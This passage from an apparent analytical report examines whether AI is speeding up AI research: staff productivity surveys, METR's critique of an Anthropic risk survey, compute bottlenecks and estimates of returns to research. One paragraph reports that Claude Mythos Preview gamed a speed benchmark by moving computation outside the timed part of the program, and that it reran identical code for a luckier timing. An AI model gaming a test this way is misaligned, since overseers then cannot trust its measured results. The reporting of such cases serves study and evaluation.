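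The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If Claude also writes 1.83 times as many lines as a person for the same function, a rough guess taken from the 2025 trial, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, counting coding agents alone, but notes that others at METR disagree. This seems a fair central estimate, but it assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps the research. The true figure is lower if they build extra tools because doing so has become easy and enjoyable, and higher if AI also helps with reading, writing and planning.

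Outsiders can partly check for a speedup using the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. If the estimates are roughly right, AI must be increasing the volume of output on those days, because no one could do that much unaided. The estimates don't measure how valuable the changes were.

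### Running experiments and choosing them

By Amdahl's law, a large speed-up requires AI to help with nearly all of the research, including deciding what to do. Anthropic reports much more progress on carrying out experiments than on choosing them.

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would speed up by far less than 52 times. The test also shows why people still need to check results. Anthropic reports in Mythos Preview's system card, the document describing the model's tests, that the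 model sometimes moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic excluded those runs.

AI agents can also carry out a longer project when people define it well. Anthropic gave a group of them the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

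To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. The models had an advantage in this test because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose poorly. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

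The system card gives examples of Mythos Preview's weak judgement. The model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some of them after asking twice for a fact-check. On another task, it ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising, mostly rerunning identical code to get a faster timing by chance. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries were cases where the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

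Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research greatly even without good research taste. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still set the direction, and that is 5 per cent of the original work, AI can make research at most 20 times faster. If people still choose problems, check results and decide which ones to trust, and these tasks add up to 20 per cent, the limit is 5 times. Anthropic has not published a measurement of this share, so outsiders can't tell which limit is closer to the truth.

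### What staff estimate, and how far to trust them

Staff surveys estimate the whole speed-up as a single number. In an early one, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive as a result. Anthropic's November 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 drew on another internal survey, in which fewer than twenty heavy users of Claude reported a median gain of about two times and a mean gain of more than three times.

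In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools.

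METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would have given the same answer. Anthropic told employees at the start of the questionnaire that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

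Five of the 16 at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised the company for counting the missing answer as a "no". METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure in them, but it noted that people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

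METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people kept setting the direction. This is the most important criticism for the self-improvement loop, because a survey about replacing researchers can miss a large speed-up of the researchers who remain. The survey's framing also probably led staff to understate what AI could do, whereas people who estimate their own productivity tend to overstate it.

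One of 18 Anthropic employees asked about Mythos Preview thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time the company did not follow up on the answers, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. Anthropic also polled 130 research staff about productivity in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value extra work. Anthropic finds the overall picture plausible but thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

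Redwood Research estimates that if the fourfold figure were a true serial speed-up, AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times faster, since it also depends on compute. That would be close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. The post's author would also cut the median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to 1.3, and the forecast for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to 2.5. This is mainly because a true fourfold gain would show that today's models are much closer to those milestones than the author had thought.

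The author does not believe the figure, and guesses with low confidence that the serial speed-up was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for engineering work alone. Estimates for roughly the same period at one company therefore range from about 1.5 to 4, with Kwa's 2.5 in between. Redwood objects that Anthropic published such a consequential number without giving the exact question or clearly stating what the company itself believed. Respondents may have estimated the serial speed-up, or only how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, which can be a far larger number.

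The highest figure so far is also the least documented. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally put their gain from the company's internal models at about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR, was commenting on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and thinks the figure fits the doubled pace of progress described there. If the figure is a serial speed-up, meaning that the same work is finished 12 times faster, AI must have taken over or sped up more than eleven-twelfths of what researchers used to do, including meetings, planning and waiting for results. Yet when Anthropic released Mythos 5 earlier in the year, it judged the model "well below the capability level of our human engineers" on automated AI research. A model can be very useful to engineers without equalling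 them, and the internal models may be much stronger, but a twelvefold gain would leave little room for the weaknesses Anthropic described in the spring.

The loop's strength depends less on the size of the speed-up than on how quickly it grows as models improve. If staff always exaggerated by the same factor, their estimates would all be too high, but the growth rate would still be right. The estimates in Anthropic's surveys rose from 2 to 4 to 12 times within a year. Taken at face value, that would mean the speed-up responds very strongly to capability, but Anthropic asked different groups different questions, and exaggeration may itself grow as AI makes more low-value work easy to do. METR asked 349 people the same question for several dates. They put the value gain from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This is the only one of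 these trends in which the question stayed the same, but most of the respondents did not have access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so their slower rise does not refute the company's figures.

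## Whether computing power holds the research back

Researchers who work faster still need chips to test their ideas. How much their speed adds to total research effort therefore depends on how well extra thinking can make up for experiments they lack the chips to run. Nobody has measured this reliably.

### How labour and compute combine

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Write L for labour, E for experiment compute and R for research effort, each as a multiple of its starting level. Then

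R = [w × L^ρ + (1 − w) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight on labour and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^w × E^(1−w).

With equal weights and fixed compute, research effort rises by these multiples as labour grows:

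| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

A tenfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by between 1.8 and 4.3, depending on σ, so σ makes a moderate difference at first. After a thousandfold rise, the highest multiple is more than 130 times the lowest. A company's experience with today's AI tools is therefore a poor guide to how much compute will limit research later.

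The elasticity also changes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for a company whose AI can fully replace its researchers and whose compute is fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, a return to research above 1 is enough, as in the simple model. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the return multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights the return must be above 2. If labour and compute are complements, research effort approaches a ceiling and progress eventually slows, however high the return. The only exception is if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

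### Four laboratories and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can substitute compute for researchers, the more it should respond by buying extra compute per researcher. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it should hardly change the mix.

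The first version of the analysis uses the raw amount of compute. Across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6 per cent more experiment compute per employee. That makes σ about 2.6, so labour and compute would be good substitutes.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. If a company has ten times as much compute for experiments, but its largest training run also uses ten times as much, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

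The results conflict because a unit of compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. In both versions, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. They were substituting compute for labour if compute was getting cheaper, but paying more for something they could not do without if experiments were getting more expensive.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments at each company constant, so a regression cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

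The one-third ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to final training runs and 90 per cent to experiments. Differing definitions may explain much of the gap, since the 90 per cent includes any training that did not directly shape a released model. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same for a decade, but there is no evidence that it did.

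The estimate based on raw compute is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements, although 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1. They still describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. The staff numbers also include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

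In replies to online comments, Whitfill also accepted that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of compute fell faster than the data show. Correcting for this would move the estimate of 2.58 closer to 1. Whitfill agreed that σ might change over time, too. If it began above 1 and later fell below it, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

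### The case that experiments set the pace

AI companies spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Besides OpenAI's 90 per cent, Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models. This spending shows that experiments are worth their cost, but not that they are essential. A company might also run many of them because they are cheaper than the thinking that could replace them.

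Some ideas may also need large tests to show their value. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A researcher who could do only the small run might discard a valuable idea. Even once discovered, such ideas would help less if training compute stayed fixed. Davidson thinks this second effect is small, because companies probably measure progress over a few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the result much. Even if that is right, small tests may not be enough to find such ideas.

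Sceptics have used data from other industries to estimate how much compute limits AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses an argument from Epoch AI, which noted that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that a value this low in AI research would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought calculated that, at that value, progress without more compute could never exceed about six times today's pace, and would slow as it approached that limit because ideas get harder to find.

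Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, reply that algorithmic progress has historically reduced the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. They can also run twice as many AI researchers, so both inputs double and research effort doubles, whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is above 1, which is again the threshold, even if labour and compute are complements.

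Whitfill accepted this argument for raw compute but not for near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms make a small test more informative, but they also make the frontier model more capable, and the two effects cancel. Whitfill raised the possibility, without working it through, that the company might avoid this problem if it stopped enlarging its frontier model and used the efficiency gains to run more tests at that level.

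Forethought gives a historical reason to doubt that near-frontier tests are indispensable. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such tests the world could run fell significantly, but algorithmic progress did not slow accordingly. This is good evidence against the extreme case of σ = 0. It is weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing tests.

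Abundant AI labour could also get more out of each chip by drawing conclusions from smaller runs, designing more informative tests, stopping failing runs early and speeding up the code. These gains would make the early part of an acceleration less dependent on compute. Sceptics reply that a company will eventually run out of ways to improve its experiments, while new ideas will keep requiring more experiments.

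The manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI. Estimates like it often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a self-improvement loop could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than of having better ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in a company were as good as its best employee.

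Forethought's preferred range for σ is about 0.83 to 1, mainly because ceilings below about 30 times today's speed seem implausibly low when there are so many ways to use compute more efficiently. Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. The note puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent. Compute is therefore a major reason for doubt even among people who take the explosion seriously.

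Direct evidence from inside a company could narrow this range. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the analysis dealt with experiment compute.

### What a doubling of progress requires

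Cotra assumes that AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's investigation roughly suggests, and works backwards to the labour speed-up that would have caused it.

The calculation treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Let c be the number of doublings a year that used to come from training compute, and a the number that came from better algorithms. Total progress was c + a, and doubling it means reaching 2(c + a). If training compute still contributes c, algorithms must contribute 2a + c, so software progress must be 2 + c/a times as fast as before.

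Software progress has to become three times as fast if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3 fits published growth rates. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and estimates of algorithmic progress include threefold and tenfold a year. If training compute grows as fast as the stock of chips, the ratio of compute's contribution to that of algorithms (c/a) is about 1.1 with the slower estimate and 0.5 with the faster one.

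*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This gives some support to the assumption that training compute kept its old pace.

Cotra then converts the software speed-up into a labour speed-up, using a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so the labour speed-up is the square of the software speed-up. A software speed-up of 2.5 implies a labour speed-up of 6.25, and a software speed-up of 3 implies 9. Cotra widens the range to between 4 and 9 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, which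 would require a labour speed-up of about 4 to 6 in Cotra's model.

The answer is sensitive to the weights. With a weight w on labour, the required speed-up is the software speed-up raised to the power 1/w:

| Weight on labour | Software 2.5 times as fast (c/a = 0.5) | 3 times (c/a = 1) | 4 times (c/a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 | 102 |
| 0.41 | 9.3 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 | 16 |
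| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Two of these weights have some basis in evidence or expert judgement. According to press figures that Whitfill cites, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If each input contributes in proportion to its spending, labour's weight is 0.41. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses 0.55. For weights between these two and c/a between 0.5 and 1, the required speed-up ranges from about 5 to 14. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report falls within this range, but so would many other figures, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

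Dropping the Cobb-Douglas assumption widens the range further. With equal weights and σ = 0.7, researchers would have to work 12 times as fast to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, and 26 times as fast to triple it. With σ = 2, they would have to work only 4.7 and 6.1 times as fast. With σ = 0.5, no labour speed-up would reach either target, because research effort could at most double. If a company did double its overall progress through AI labour alone, with compute on its old path, complementarity this strong could not be right.

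That condition may not hold for experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If labour and experiment compute both rise to 2.5 times their previous trend, then under Greenblatt's weights software progress also becomes 2.5 times as fast, and the labour speed-up required is only 2.5 instead of 5.3. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half once the extra compute is counted separately. METR's finding about training compute does not rebut this objection, because a company can expand its experiments without enlarging its final training runs. AI could still be credited indirectly, since the company bought the extra compute in response to AI's help, but the labour speed-up would be much smaller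 than Cotra's calculation implies.

Testing Tadepalli's argument would require data on how much compute Anthropic has used for experiments over time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but this cannot show whether experiment compute grew faster after AI began to help.

If experiment compute matters this much, restricting it should slow progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of their compute and use the rest for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A delay of that length implies that compute constrains research, but that faster AI researchers could eventually overcome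 the constraint.

Cotra also accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, which means the labour speed-up must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about 10 after several months of faster progress. This figure depends heavily on β, the exponent in the Jones law for how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a company needed a speed-up of 6.25 at the start, and its algorithmic efficiency is now one doubling ahead of its old path. If λ is 1 and the weights are equal, it now needs a speed-up of 12.5 when β is 0.5, and 25 when β is 1.

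### When revenue buys more chips

Compute can become part of the self-improvement loop, because revenue from better models can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies. It can happen before AI transforms the wider economy.

In this model, progress accelerates when the strengths of three channels total more than 1. The first is the software loop. In the second, revenue pays for training compute and data, which improve the next model even if nobody finds a new algorithm. In the third, revenue pays for experiments and AI researchers, which speed up the search for algorithms. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the other two channels added 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

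Revenue has grown fast enough to make this channel important. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up. This shift explains much of the acceleration, which might otherwise look like a feedback loop gathering speed.

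Chips have not kept up with this revenue. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. A company can give every AI researcher a better algorithm as soon as it has tested one, but it has to earn or borrow the money for new chips, wait for delivery and find the electricity to run them. Power, capital and the growth of the wider economy may limit how long compute can keep expanding at this rate.

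AI might eventually speed up chip-making as well. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive economic growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns in hardware research have diminished much more slowly. In their basic model, automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for an explosion. That low figure comes from a Cobb-Douglas model, in which tasks that only people can do cannot hold everything else back. Davidson and colleagues also find that growth just above the threshold might take many decades to become explosive.

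Even slow growth in compute loosens the constraint. In the CES formula, doubling experiment compute doubles the ceiling on research effort. At the recent rate of one doubling every seven months, a company limited to twice its starting effort would be limited to four times its starting effort seven months later. Some of that increase would only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If labour and compute are strong complements and experiments do not come to need less compute, then however quickly AI researchers think, research effort can grow only as fast as the supply of chips in the long run.

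## Whether new ideas get harder to find

Research effort strengthens the loop only if it produces better algorithms. The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. The loop's strength is proportional to r, so overestimating r by a factor of two overestimates the loop's strength by the same factor, and published estimates of r differ by more than a factor of two.

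### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual way to estimate r is to count doublings. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. Yearly growth can be converted to doublings, so efficiency that triples every year doubles 1.58 times a year, and efficiency that grows tenfold every year doubles 3.32 times.

The method assumes that efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Under the Jones law, growing effort raises that rate and growing difficulty lowers it, so the rate is steady when the two effects cancel. They cancel only if efficiency doubles r times as often as effort does. Cunningham and colleagues consider the assumption of steady growth reasonable for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth, but they don't expect it to hold if a self-improvement loop takes off.

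The ratio of efficiency growth to research effort growth can misstate r when growth is not steady. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that r is 1, and a company that has long doubled its research effort every year starts to quadruple it. Efficiency growth would respond only gradually, so the ratio would be 0.5 at first, 0.8 after a year and 0.94 after two years, although r would still be 1.

Recent growth may well have been unsteady. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Loss also depends on training compute, so algorithms did not necessarily improve seven times as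 fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more mundane explanation for the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and put two years of accumulated research into its models at once. If so, estimates of r would be too low if based on OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models, and too high if based on its 2026 models. If AI's help caused the jump instead, an analyst would have to count that help as research effort, and OpenAI has not published enough data for that.

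### What other fields suggest

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied returns to research across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Epoch AI cites their value of r as about 0.32 and got 0.25 in its own replication. Doubling productivity takes almost nine times the cumulative research effort at 0.32 and sixteen times at 0.25.

Returns in software look higher. Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play as much, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be 1.

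For each of four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only a single average rate of improvement, which it combined with counts of authors publishing in the field and broad prior assumptions about r. All four median estimates of r are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin. For image recognition, the middle 90 per cent of the estimates runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

Forethought also gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds, at about 4. This is based on the typical family of algorithms improving by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Forethought puts little trust in this estimate, and nearly half of the families barely improved.

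| Field | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | Research spending, adjusted for wages | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Publishing authors | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Publishing authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Publishing authors | 1.6 |
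| Solvers for logic problems | Publishing authors | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | Programming jobs and degrees | about 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | Research spending | about 5 |

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, which has the best data, while Forethought gives more to image recognition, which is most like modern AI because it also relies on training neural networks. The measures of progress also differ. The image recognition figure concerns the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns the amount of training data. Neither measures the cost of running a trained system, which determines the size of an AI workforce.

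In the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson start from these figures to estimate r for AI, then adjust it upward twice. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning and methods that let a model run faster, add to the gains from better training algorithms and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures partly miss, might double it again. Their best guess is that r has been between about 1 and 4. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because growing compute may have produced much of the historical progress.

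In proportional terms, the threshold of 1 is in the middle of that final range, and each adjustment is as large as the distance from the threshold to either end. Because the adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, the range is weak evidence of which side of the threshold AI research is on.

Forethought's r also differs from the one Cunningham and colleagues use. Forethought counts a new capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. Cunningham and colleagues put the effect of capability on research into a separate factor, so using Forethought's r in their formula would count that effect twice.

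### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates for language models start with the numerator of r, the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012, an almost threefold efficiency gain each year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. If research effort triples every year, this uncertainty alone means r could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.

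Pretraining is only part of how companies build a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole process, 3.5-fold a year (Whitfill and others, 2025) and tenfold a year (Ho, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year. It places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Including the later stages of training explains part of the gap between threefold and tenfold, but not the gap between 3.5-fold and tenfold, because both of those estimates cover the whole process.

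Algorithmic progress also depends on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold a year for small models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until training compute has grown enough to exploit them, so progress stops soon after compute stops growing.

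The evidence conflicts even for small models. Growth of 1.5-fold a year compounds to a 17-fold gain over seven years, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' 700-fold saving for models at the level of GPT-2 amounts to about 2.5-fold a year.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how this dependence on scale can inflate r. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. But in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, the company could not enlarge its training runs. The fairer test is to use the new algorithms to train a model with the original 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

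Even the small correction that Davidson expects in practice would matter if r is close to 1. If research effort tripled during the year in this example, the correction would lower r from 1.1 to 0.83. Public estimates probably need a larger correction than a company's own estimates, because they often compare models several years apart, and training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over much of that time.

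However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that outsiders have usually overestimated the training compute of Claude models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which quotes this disclosure, adds that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. One reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

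Outsiders usually calculate algorithmic progress as the part of a model's improvement that extra training compute does not explain. If the model used less compute than they assumed, their estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. Suppose an analyst believes that efficiency grew ninefold over two years, or threefold a year, but has overestimated the newer model's compute by a factor of three. Efficiency really grew 27-fold, or 5.2-fold a year. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 1.5 instead of 1.

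That calculation holds only if the error grew over time. If outsiders had always overestimated Claude's training compute by a factor of three, both old and new algorithms would be better than they thought, and the growth rate would not change. A growing error is plausible because public information about training compute has become scarce since 2024. In that case, the disclosure would raise estimates that rely on recent models but would not change the threefold estimate of 2024. It would also weaken the objection about scale, because if training compute grew more slowly than outsiders thought, it inflated the measured gains less.

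The correction may apply mainly to Anthropic. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), includes similar remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He says much of the recent improvement came from algorithms and that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. An analyst who compares a recent Claude model with an older model from a less efficient company would mistake part of Anthropic's efficiency lead for progress over time.

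### How fast research effort grows

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the denominator by averaging the growth rates of several inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. These counts include people who do no research, so if companies hired researchers more slowly than other staff, r is higher than it appears. For experiment compute, the best public substitute is the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. An individual company's experiment compute may have grown faster or more slowly.

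With labour weighted at 0.41, based on OpenAI's 2024 spending, these rates imply that research effort grew between 2.7- and 3.2-fold a year. This range is much narrower than the one for efficiency, but the estimate leaves out AI labour, for which there is no public record of spending over time. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its compute allocation, along with a measure of how much research AI performs, but the snapshot covers one company at one moment and so gives no growth rate.

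Ignoring AI's help to researchers made little difference when AI tools were weak, but it could now cause a large error. Suppose that in one year staff and chips both grow threefold, AI doubles each researcher's productivity, and labour has half the weight in research effort. Effort then grows 4.2-fold instead of threefold. If efficiency also triples, the true value of r is 0.76, but an analyst who ignored AI would calculate 1 and conclude that ideas were easier to find than they were.

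OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months, which gives some idea of how fast AI labour is growing. Cunningham and colleagues infer that research effort is now growing much faster than before, but the shift alone doesn't establish this. If OpenAI was already dividing its compute sensibly, a chip was worth about as much in experiments as in running AI coders, so moving it from one use to the other added little. Research effort would have grown faster if OpenAI's total research compute did, or if its models became more useful. More useful models are a likely reason for the shift, but the 100-fold figure doesn't measure how much more useful they became.

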